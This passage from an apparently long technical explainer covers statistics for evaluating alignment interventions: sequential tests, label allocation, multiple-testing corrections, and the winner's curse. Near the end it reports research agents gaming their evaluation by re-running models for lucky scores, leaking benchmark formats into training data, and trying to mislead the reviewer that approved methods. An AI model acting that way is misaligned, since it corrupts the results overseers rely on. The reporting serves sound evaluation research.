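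They also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Their method could continue to the end of a benchmark of about 14,400 examples, so this difference does not show that sequential tests are more powerful. A single test on the full benchmark would have separated at least roughly as many pairs, but used more examples. The advantage of the sequential method is that an evaluator does not have to guess the right sample size.

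Savings also depend on the benchmark. Khosravi and Huo's method had settled the order of half the distinguishable pairs among 20 leading models halfway through MMLU, but only 2% halfway through WinoGrande. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), comparing closely matched models may require almost the full benchmark. Alignment researchers who compare small changes to a recipe should expect modest savings.

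### Deciding which responses people label

Human labels are usually the most expensive part of an evaluation, so stopping early saves the most there. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a method called SOLD for deciding whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. A judge predicts the outcome of every prompt, and people label one prompt at a time until the evidence is conclusive.

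The outcome Y of a prompt is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy, θ, is the average of Y over the pool of prompts, and the developer chooses a tolerance δ. SOLD runs four one-sided betting tests at once:

- rejecting θ ≤ δ means that the update improved accuracy;
- rejecting θ ≥ −δ means that it worsened accuracy;
- rejecting both θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ means that any change is within the tolerance. (This is an equivalence test, which the section on showing no harm explains.)

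Each test rejects its hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 for a 5% error rate. Whatever the true change is, a decision can be wrong only if the tests reject one of two true hypotheses. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being rejected, so the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

Each label produces an estimate of θ by prediction-powered inference:

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

Here μ is the judge's average prediction over the pool, m is its prediction for the labelled prompt, and r is how often the method draws that prompt relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r keeps the estimate unbiased even though some prompts are more likely to be chosen. Evaluators can therefore use earlier labels to guide which transcripts people read next, as long as they draw the transcripts at random with known probabilities and weight by 1/r. The first test multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − δ).

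The usual advice, called Neyman allocation, is to label the prompts the judge is least certain about. This minimises the variance of the estimate but can make betting very slow. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so m is about 0.985, and μ is 0.10. If the method draws this prompt at a fifth of the uniform rate and the label turns out to be −1, then Z = 0.10 − 1.985/0.2 = −9.8. The wealth must never become negative, so with δ = 0.05 the stake on every prompt has to stay below about 0.10, compared with 0.52 at the uniform rate. SOLD avoids this by labelling each prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

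The same restriction helps explain a result in Hsu and Shekhar (2026), *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They built confidence sequences for one model's accuracy and used the records of earlier models to choose informative questions. No rule for choosing questions was best on every simulated dataset, and uniform sampling was often competitive. In one experiment with betting tests, choosing the questions expected to add the most evidence did much worse than uniform sampling, even though the true probability of a correct answer was known for every question.

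In simulations with 3,000 prompts, uniform labelling without a judge needed 2.45 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and Neyman allocation 6.49 times as many. Uniform labelling with the judge's predictions needed only 1.16 times as many, so most of the saving came from using the judge at all. The results were similar on real updates:

| Method | Labels relative to SOLD, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Uniform, with the judge's predictions | 1.36 |
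| Uniform, without a judge | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 9.47 |

On EVOUNA, a collection of questions with human verdicts on the answers of five systems, uniform labelling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD. None of the methods made a wrong decision in 28,800 runs on the two datasets. All the competing methods were also sequential, so these ratios do not measure the saving over a design with a fixed number of labels. The saving is limited when the true change is close to the tolerance. In the four EVOUNA cases where accuracy improved by just more than the tolerance, labelling every prompt on which the answers differed took only about twice as many labels as SOLD.

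The 5% guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge increases the number of labels needed. When the simulated judge was severely overconfident, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels unless it refitted the judge's probabilities to the labels collected so far. The guarantee does assume that the human labels are correct. SOLD could also compare misbehaviour if people labelled responses as acceptable or misaligned, though Zhou and colleagues tested it only on accuracy.

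### Prompts or training runs?

A sequential test over prompts compares two checkpoints rather than the recipes that produced them. If it continues long enough, it will detect even the chance difference between single runs of two equally good recipes.

To test a claim about recipes, the sequence must be made up of training runs. *AdaStop* (2023) is an early example of adaptive testing for reinforcement-learning agents, which researchers compare using runs with different seeds. Suppose a laboratory trains one run of each recipe at a time, scores each run on 300 new prompts and plans at most five pairs. As in the earlier example, σ is 4 points, the difference within a pair has a standard error of 6.4 points, and the laboratory hopes for an 8-point improvement.

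With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the rule becomes very simple. The laboratory stops when the differences add up to 4.562 × 6.4 = 29.2 points, whichever pair it has reached. A betting test for normally distributed differences multiplies the wealth by

exp(8d/6.4² − 8²/(2 × 6.4²))

after each pair, where d is the control run's rate minus the treated run's rate, in points. This factor averages 1 if the recipes are equally good and exceeds 1 whenever d is above 4.

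| Pair | Difference | Running total | Total for p < 0.05, looks ignored | Total for O'Brien–Fleming | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 12.5 | 29.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 17.7 | 29.2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 24 | 21.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 31 | 25.1 | 29.2 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 60.4 |

A researcher who did not correct for the repeated looks would stop after the third pair. O'Brien–Fleming allows stopping after the fourth. The betting test requires a wealth of at least 40, so it allows stopping after the fifth. If the fifth pair had been disappointing, only the betting test would have allowed the laboratory to add a sixth.

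Both methods assume that σ is known. If σ were really 6 points, the standard error would be 9.0 and the O'Brien–Fleming rule would give false positives more than 15% of the time. When σ is unknown, SISCER advises converting each threshold into a p-value and comparing it with the p-value from a t-test. With few runs, this makes early stopping very hard. Another option is to bet only on which run of each pair will misbehave less. This doesn't require σ, but it ignores the size of the difference. In the example, it would take roughly ten pairs on average.

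The analysis has to include every pair that the laboratory starts. Abandoning a treated run because it looks bad halfway through would bias the comparison, and so would adding prompts to a run until its score looks good.

### Stopping for futility or harm

Researchers may also want to stop when the experiment is unlikely to succeed, which is called stopping for *futility*. In the design with five looks at up to 500 responses per arm, suppose the gap is only 1 point after 300 responses per arm. O'Brien–Fleming requires a final gap of 5.0 points, so the last 200 responses per arm would have to show a gap of at least (500 × 5.0 − 300 × 1)/200 = 11 points. The chance of this is about 15% if the true difference is 7 points and about 0.5% if it is 1 point. These probabilities are the *conditional power* under each assumption.

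Stopping for futility cannot increase false positives, because it never declares an effect. It can lower power, so the rule belongs in the plan. Stopping for futility also doesn't show that the intervention failed. After 300 responses, even an ordinary 95% interval would run from about −5 to 7 points, which includes the hoped-for effect.

An experiment also needs a stopping boundary for harm. SISCER describes a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The investigators were so sure the drugs would help that they proposed a one-sided test, but the monitoring board insisted on a boundary for harm as well. After 48 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, 35 of them among treated patients, the results crossed that boundary and the board stopped two of the drugs.

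### Estimates after stopping early

An experiment that stops early because the effect looks large overestimates that effect on average. In the five-look example, O'Brien–Fleming allows stopping for benefit after 200 responses per arm only if the gap is at least 12.5 points. If the true difference is 7 points, every experiment that stops for benefit at that look overestimates it by about 80% or more.

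The average bias is smaller. Suppose the true difference is again 7 points and there is one interim look, after 250 of 500 responses per arm, with the Pocock threshold of 2.178 for two looks.

| | Share of experiments | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 250 responses per arm | 44% | 10.1 points |
| Continue to 500 | 56% | 5.8 points |
| All experiments | 100% | 7.7 points |

Experiments that continue underestimate the effect because their first halves were less favourable than average. Weighting every experiment by its number of responses gives the correct average of 7.0 points. A literature review of only the experiments that stopped early would give 10.1 points.

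Early stopping also makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, but a confidence sequence remains valid. Group-sequential software can calculate an interval adjusted for the interim looks at the data. If the size of the effect matters for the decision, the laboratory can stop testing when the direction is clear, then estimate the size from new prompts or, for a claim about recipes, from new training runs.

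## How should results on many metrics be judged together?

Testing many metrics raises the false positive rate, just as testing one metric repeatedly does. An alignment study may score its variants on blackmail, sabotage, sycophancy, needless refusals and a dozen capability benchmarks, and test each difference separately.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose an intervention changes none of 20 metrics, and a laboratory tests each metric at the 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰ = 36%, so the laboratory declares at least one false effect 64% of the time. The average number of false effects is 20 × 0.05 = 1, whether or not the tests are independent, but dependence changes how they cluster. If the 20 metrics were exact copies of one another, 95% of studies would have no false positives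 and 5% would have 20.

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Controlling it is useful when a single false positive could lead to a wrong decision, for example when a recipe will be adopted if it improves any one of several misconduct scores.

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive, counted as zero if there are none. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling this rate instead of the family-wise rate. The FDR equals the family-wise rate when no effect is real and is smaller otherwise, so controlling it can leave more power. This suits screening, where a false positive leads only to a wasted follow-up experiment.

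The FDR is an average over repeated studies, so the proportion of false results in any one study can be very different. For example, if studies measure 20 copies of the same metric and there is no real effect, an FDR of 5% means that 95% of studies report no effects and the other 5% report only false ones. The FDR guarantee also applies only to the full list of positive results, so it may not hold for a few that someone picks from the list afterwards.

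### Four ways to read ten p-values

The *Bonferroni* method compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%. *Holm's* method compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni.

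The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method (BH) controls the false discovery rate (FDR). It compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with k × 0.05/m, finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below that threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
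| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Uncorrected testing accepts six results, BH five, and Bonferroni and Holm two each. BH sets the threshold for the fifth rank at 0.025 because ten tests with no real effects would produce 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 p-values below it on average, which is 5% of the five results found there. BH can also accept a result that misses its own threshold. If the third p-value had been 0.016, BH would still have accepted it, because the fifth one passes.

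Controlling the family-wise rate greatly reduces power. An effect that a single test detects 80% of the time is detected only 41% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 20 metrics, and restoring the power takes 1.9 times as many prompts. For the 40 model comparisons described earlier, Kotawala puts the factor at 2.11, and the number of unresolved comparisons rose from 11 to 14. All the significant gaps above 5 points remained significant under BH.

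### Which tests belong to one family?

A *family* is the set of tests used to draw one conclusion. It includes every test that the researchers would have reported if it had come out well. A laboratory that decides separately whether an intervention reduces misconduct and whether it harms coding ability can treat the tests for each question as a separate family. If a good result on any of these tests would count as success, they all belong to one family.

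The claim therefore determines which tests belong to the family. Kotawala declared two families for a leaderboard of ten models before looking at the p-values. One contains the nine tests needed to claim that each model beats the one ranked just below it, and the other contains the 45 needed for claims about any pair.

Researchers need to fix the family in advance because which metrics it includes can change the results. Adding an eleventh metric with a p-value of 0.9 to the table would cut the results that BH accepts from five to three. Adding 13 metrics that were certain to change would instead make the p-value of 0.041 significant.

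Naming one or two *primary metrics* in advance avoids most of the loss of power. The metric with a p-value of 0.012 fails under Holm as one of ten equal metrics, but if it had been the only primary metric, the laboratory could have tested it at the full 5% level and declared an effect. With two primary metrics, it could test each at the 2.5% level. The remaining metrics form a second family whose results are leads for further work. But if the laboratory had chosen the metric with a p-value of 0.06 as its only primary metric, the study would have no positive answer to its main question, however well the other metrics did. The primary metric should be the one the decision depends on, even if another seems more likely to show an effect.

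*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) also separates confirmatory from exploratory results, but does so based on the p-values. Gong and Wen ran 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edit were associated with gains or losses in accuracy. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, when about three would be expected by chance, and two remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction. The paper calls those two confirmatory and the rest exploratory. Labels assigned this way don't preserve statistical power for the questions that mattered most beforehand. Gong and Wen did do the steps in the right order, calculating standard errors by resampling whole blocks of related observations before correcting for the number of tests.

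### Composite scores and pooled estimates

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to average several metrics into one score. If m metrics have equal standard errors s and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average is

s × √[(1 + (m − 1)r)/m]

With ten metrics and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is 0.61s. If every metric improves by 1.5 standard errors, no single test is significant, but the average improves by 1.5/0.61 = 2.5 of its own standard errors (p = 0.014). If one metric improves by three standard errors and the others don't change, the average improves by only half of its own standard error, and a test of the average misses the effect.

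A composite score can also hide a trade-off, such as less blackmail but more sycophancy, and its weights are value judgements. Publishing the component scores beside it reveals any trade-off.

A *hierarchical model* keeps the metrics separate but lets them inform one another. It assumes that the true effects on related metrics scatter around a common average with a standard deviation of τ. The estimate for each metric is then a mixture of its own result and the average, in which its own result has the weight

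τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose the average improvement is 4 points, τ is 2 and s is 3. The weight is 4/13 = 0.31, so an observed improvement of 12 points becomes 4 + 0.31 × 8 = 6.5. The uncertainty for each metric falls from 3.0 to about 1.7 points if the average is well known. Extreme results move furthest toward the average, which guards against overstating an improvement that was partly luck.

Shrinkage is harmful when one metric really behaves differently from the others. In the same example, it turns a 2-point worsening on one metric into an estimated improvement of 2.2 points. Pooling therefore makes sense for several measures of the same misconduct, but a possible side effect should be estimated separately.

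### When all the metrics come from one run

Random variation in training affects all metrics measured on the same checkpoint. One run may by chance produce a checkpoint that scores better on blackmail, sabotage and deception together, and a hierarchical model would count this chance improvement as part of the intervention's average effect.

No correction for the number of metrics can fix p-values calculated without the variance between runs. Suppose a study has one run per arm and measures 20 metrics on separate responses. As in the earlier example, the true standard error for each metric is 6.4 points, but an analyst who ignores the variance between runs would use 3.0. If the intervention has no effect, each test has a 36% chance of a false positive, so the study would produce about seven on average.

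Even the Bonferroni correction fails here. If chance variation between runs shifts all 20 metrics equally, about 56% of studies still have at least one false positive, instead of 5%. These false positives nearly always point in the same direction, so they look like a consistent effect. If the chance variation is separate for each metric, 97% of studies have at least one false positive. The smallest of the ten p-values in the table was 0.001. If it came from a test with this fault, the correct value would be about 0.12, which is not significant even before correcting for multiple metrics.

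The remedy is again to calculate each p-value from the spread between several runs per arm. With few runs, however, permutation p-values may be too large to remain significant after correction. With five runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten metrics.

A different permutation test avoids this problem. The analyst repeatedly reassigns the labels of whole runs, keeping each run's scores on all metrics together, and records the largest t-value on any metric for each reassignment. Comparing each real t-value with these maxima controls the family-wise error rate, provided that an intervention with no effect would also leave the spread of scores unchanged. Five runs per arm can then give a corrected p-value of 0.008. The method also accounts for correlation between metrics. With 20 copies of one metric, the correction does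 not raise the p-value, because all 20 t-values are equal.

### Does Benjamini–Hochberg survive dependence?

Even if the p-values account for variation between runs, the metrics are still correlated, and the original guarantee of BH assumed independent tests. *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that BH also controls the FDR under *positive regression dependence*. Roughly, this means that when an unaffected metric has a small p-value, the other p-values tend to be small too. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the example of one-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed statistics.

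Shared training luck often produces this pattern among measures of misconduct, but may not when metrics trade off. A run that happens to refuse more requests will help with fewer harmful ones and also refuse more harmless ones, which improves one score and worsens the other. Two-sided tests also need not have the property, even when the underlying scores are positively correlated.

In the worst case, dependence between metrics multiplies the FDR of BH by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 20 metrics, this sum is 3.6, so the FDR could reach 18%. The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* method (BY) divides every BH threshold by the sum and is valid under any dependence. For ten metrics, the sum is 2.93 and the first two thresholds become 0.0017 and 0.0034, so BY accepts only the result with a p-value of 0.001.

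Holm accepts two results in that example and also needs no assumption about dependence. Since the FDR never exceeds the family-wise rate, Holm keeps the FDR below 5% as well, so it is better here. BY's thresholds are looser than Bonferroni's only from the third rank onwards, so BY is worth using for long lists with many real effects.

Wang and Ramdas's *e-BH* method uses e-values, the measure of evidence from betting tests, where large values count against the null hypothesis. It accepts the k largest of m e-values, for the largest k at which

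k-th largest e-value ≥ m/(0.05 × k)

With ten metrics, a single result needs an e-value of 200, and five results need at least 40 each.

e-BH keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5% under any dependence between the e-values. If it accepts R of the m results, each accepted result has an e-value of at least m/(0.05R), so 1/R is at most 0.05/m times that e-value. The share of false discoveries is the sum of 1/R over the accepted results that are false, so it is at most 0.05/m times the sum of the e-values of all true null hypotheses. There are at most m of these e-values, and each has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most 5%. Dependence doesn't affect this bound because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms are related.

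An analyst who has only p-values can convert them with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), choosing κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. For κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes 15.8. Even the best κ gives only 53, so e-BH would accept none of the ten results. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH typically has no more power than BH when the e-values are only converted p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's FDR is often far below the target in practice, which reduces power. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every method that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH with some set of e-values. The low power therefore comes from poor e-values rather than from the e-BH procedure.

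The e-BH method is most useful when e-values are available anyway, for example when a laboratory monitors several metrics with betting tests and may stop at any time. It also lets researchers change the list of metrics late. If they drop six of ten metrics after seeing the results, they can apply e-BH to the other four at a level of 5% × 4/10 = 2%. They can also average the e-values of related metrics, however the metrics depend on each other, to test whether the intervention changed any of them.

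### 166 tests on 26 runs

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied BH to an entire alignment study. They trained small models by reinforcement learning to stop changing their answers to suit the user. For each question, the model gives 64 answers and predicts how common each answer will be. The main version of the reward favours accurate predictions and answers that turn out more common than predicted, so it needs no answer key.

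The study reports 166 tests, and the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure at the 5% level counted as significant the 77 with p-values up to 0.0228. If the BH guarantee holds, about four of the 77 would be false on average, though nobody can say which. Mytsyk and colleagues put all the tests in one family because they regard the false discovery rate (FDR) as a property of all the comparisons in a paper. They also argue that positive dependence is plausible, because tests on the same run share questions and a starting checkpoint.

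Mytsyk and colleagues trained each configuration once, with one seed, and their z-tests and t-tests use test items, rather than training runs, as the sample. The 166 tests come from only 26 runs, with six tests on each of 16 runs and seven on each of the other ten. The 77 results are therefore evidence about the finished checkpoints, and the 5% guarantee does not extend to the training recipes that produced them.

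The strongest results would probably remain significant after accounting for variation between runs. In the main experiment, sycophancy fell from 23% to 4% on 100 questions, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Only the trained arm varies between runs, because the starting model is one fixed checkpoint. If the trained arm's standard deviation between runs were 4 points, the standard error would rise to 6.1 points and the fall would still be 3.1 standard errors. A borderline result with the same standard error would weaken from p = 0.023 to about 0.065.

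Correction also does not show whether a metric measures the right thing. In one run, the model collapsed and gave the same answer to nearly every question. Because it no longer changed its answers under pressure, its measured sycophancy fell by 24 points under one prompt, a drop that was significant after correction, while its accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points. Mytsyk and colleagues flag this result as a collapse. But all 166 tests were one-sided tests for improvement, so the loss of accuracy could not appear among the significant results.

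### Searching for behaviours instead of listing them

So far the metrics have been a fixed list, but some laboratories ask an AI agent to explore a model and report patterns in its behaviour, so the hypotheses emerge during the search. In the Google DeepMind study *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues measured how often such reports are wrong. The agents looked for patterns such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or activities that an image model depicts as right-handed.

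Five search methods that relied on the agent's own judgement had average false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. To estimate these rates, Madras and colleagues retested each reported pattern on 100 new queries. When a pattern is not real, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of such p-values exceed 0.5. Doubling the share of all p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share of false discoveries. The retests used the same agent and target model as the search, so they don't show whether a pattern would appear with differently written prompts.

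Madras and colleagues then spent half of each query budget on the search and half on testing its hypotheses with new queries, and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 0.1. This brought the average FDR down to about the target but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%. Halving the search budget may explain part of that loss. On some image tasks the FDR was still above the target, at 0.29 for one method. Madras and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes wrote hypotheses that nobody could test properly.

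Another drawback is that the number of hypotheses, m, must be fixed in advance. The proof of e-BH divides by m, which is valid only if m does not depend on the evidence. An agent that moves on to the next hypothesis once one looks convincing breaks this condition. The usual solution is to set m to the largest number the budget allows. If that is 40 and the agent tests only ten, every threshold is four times as high as necessary.

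Madras and colleagues' algorithm, DISCO, can use the number of hypotheses actually tested. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. An agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. Before the first query on each hypothesis, it fixes the statistical test.
2. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of new queries, and the target model answers them.
3. The test gives a p-value, which DISCO converts to an e-value and multiplies into the running total for that hypothesis.
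4. DISCO freezes the hypothesis if the total reaches 50 or after three batches. It abandons the hypothesis if the total falls below 0.99.

At the end, DISCO applies e-BH to all the hypotheses it tested, including the abandoned ones. In the standard version, the agent that chooses hypotheses never sees the target model's answers or the exact totals. It sees only whether each total is low, intermediate or above 50. The number of hypotheses can therefore depend on the evidence only through these coarse categories, and the proof can allow for that. For a final e-BH step at level α, the guarantee is

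FDR ≤ α × E + M × P

Here E is the average total of a hypothesis that has no real effect and has stayed below 50, taken at the permitted number of batches where that average is largest. P is the probability that a hypothesis with no real effect reaches 50, and M is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. DISCO estimates E and P by simulation and adjusts α to meet the target. A second guarantee, which uses the record of the finished search, is often tighter. It fails if any false hypothesis reached 50, and Madras and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about 3% on average.

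The table shows how many discoveries per search passed the retest, on average. The third row uses a search much like DISCO's, but with m fixed at its upper limit. The DISCO row averages the results of the standard version and a version that shows the agent exact totals.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's judgement alone | 1.0 to 4.0 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| The same searches with e-BH | 0.3 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
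| Adaptive search with e-BH, m fixed | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |

DISCO found more real patterns than even the uncorrected searches. It was also cautious, with an estimated FDR of at most about 1% against a target of 10%. A simpler rule, which declared a discovery as soon as a total passed 10, did about as well on these tasks (7.9 and 5.9), but it doesn't guarantee that the FDR stays within the target, and it exceeded the target in simulations where real behaviours were rare.

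### Searching for differences between two variants

Most of these hypotheses describe a single model. A typical null hypothesis is that an image model completes a certain kind of pattern correctly at least 90% of the time. To compare two variants, the laboratory replaces the fixed benchmark with the other variant's rate:

null hypothesis: on prompts of this kind, both variants show the behaviour equally often

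DISCO's agents already had suitable paired tests, and the comparison of French and English recipes has the same form, with languages instead of variants.

In a long search, most discoveries from testing whether the rates are exactly equal would be true but trivial. A better null hypothesis is that the rates differ by no more than a margin, such as 3 percentage points.

If the claim is about recipes, the null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal on average over all the runs each recipe could produce. Each new factor in the running total must then come from a new pair of training runs, as in any sequential test of recipes, and this is rarely affordable for a long search.

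Searching for differences on one pair of checkpoints, then testing the few it finds on new runs of both recipes, takes less compute. If DISCO finds seven differences, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/7 = 0.0071, and permutation tests need six runs per arm to reach it. The test based on the largest t-value can reach a corrected p-value of 0.029 with four runs per arm.

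## How good is the best of many variants tried?

Testing many metrics on one variant produces false positives. Trying many variants and reporting the one that scored best causes a related problem called the *winner's curse*, in which that variant's measured score is, on average, better than its true score.

### Why the top score is too good

Suppose a laboratory tries K equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The top score is the common true value plus the largest of the K errors. The probability that all K errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)ᴷ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 150 variants, this probability is one half at x = 2.6, so the best score is typically about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. The table gives the average excess.

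| Equally good variants | Average excess of the top score | In points, if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants but in direct proportion to the standard error, so noisy scores inflate the best result more than long searches do. Kutasov and colleagues reported 3%, the best result among eight injected instructions. Even with a standard error of 4 points, the best of eight equally good instructions would appear only 5.7 points better than it is, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point fall from 15% to 3%.

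Only errors that differ between variants matter for this calculation. If all the variants answer the same prompts, an unusually mild set of prompts improves every score and doesn't affect which variant scores best.

### Shrinking the winner's score

Real variants differ, and a high score is then partly merit and partly luck. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best estimate for a variant uses the same weight as the hierarchical model described earlier:

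estimated true score = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (measured score − average)

Suppose 150 variants reduce misbehaviour by 5 points on average, their measured improvements have a standard deviation of 5 points, and s is 3. Subtracting the error variance gives τ² = 25 − 9 = 16, so the weight is 16/25 = 0.64. If the best variant's measured improvement is 18 points, its estimated true improvement is 5 + 0.64 × (18 − 5) = 13.3 points. The search was worthwhile because this estimate is 8.3 points above the average, but it is also 4.7 points below the measured improvement.

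For a claim about recipes, s has to include the variation between training runs. An analyst who counted only the 1 point of response noise would use a weight of 0.96 and report 17.5 points.

The correction can be much larger when the evaluation has few questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 extra questions. When they used 16 questions to pick the best rewrite, its real advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of the measured one, depending on the model and task. The shrinkage formula predicted these ratios fairly well, but it corrected the scores too little when a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution.

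### A search through 1,601 methods

Chen and colleagues, whose ablations were described earlier, used automated researchers to search on a large scale for training methods to address ten alignment failures, each in one open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. An agent read the literature and the leaderboard, described a new method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. For each of three to five benchmarks, the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed was measured, and the score was again the geometric mean of these shares. A method therefore scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve.

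| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
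| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

(These counts add up to 1,660, although the paper's analysis of the proposals covers 1,601 methods.)

A rough calculation shows how much of these maxima could be due to luck. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If the untrained model scores 50%, the share of the gap closed on one benchmark has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over four benchmarks reduces this to about 3.5 points. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 points too high, even before counting the variation between training runs. That could be a third of the 26% for sycophancy but is a small part of the 82% for deception.

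Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues trained each idea with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

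The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues say makes it "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". With s = 3 for a single run, the best score among six equally good human ideas, each averaged over three seeds, would be about 2.2 points too high, compared with 7.9 points for the best of 150 methods.

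According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed an average of 85% of the deception gap over several searches, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%. Averaging over searches shows that the 82% result was not a fluke, but it doesn't remove the bias, because every search contributes its own maximum. Still, the bias is far too small to explain a 65-point difference.

Comparing two kinds of search is fairer when both try the same number of methods, because their best scores are then inflated by similar amounts. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and found that the two groups performed similarly.

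### Attempts at a lucky score

An agent can deliberately exploit the winner's curse to get a high score. Chen and colleagues had language models read the agents' work on all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope that noise would produce a better score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied the format of a benchmark into the training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. (Some attempts did more than one of these.) One lucky re-run of an already effective method ranked in the top three methods for the failure it targeted, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

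Repeating a measurement is good practice if the researcher averages the results, but keeping only the best of five repeats inflates the score by about 3.5 points when s = 3.

### Keeping selection apart from testing

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against this kind of bias. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the data and the reasons to expect success. The system then froze this text, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to suit the result. A monitor also checked that the code matched the description.

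The search benchmarks were used to rank the methods, and a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw was used to choose one of the top three for further testing. The chosen method was then tested with Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another over several turns of conversation. Nobody used the Petri scores to choose a method, so the winner's curse does not affect them. Choosing among three methods does inflate the held-out score, but by at most about 0.85 standard errors on average. The 82% and the other figures in the table come from the search benchmarks, so they keep the full bias from the winner's curse.

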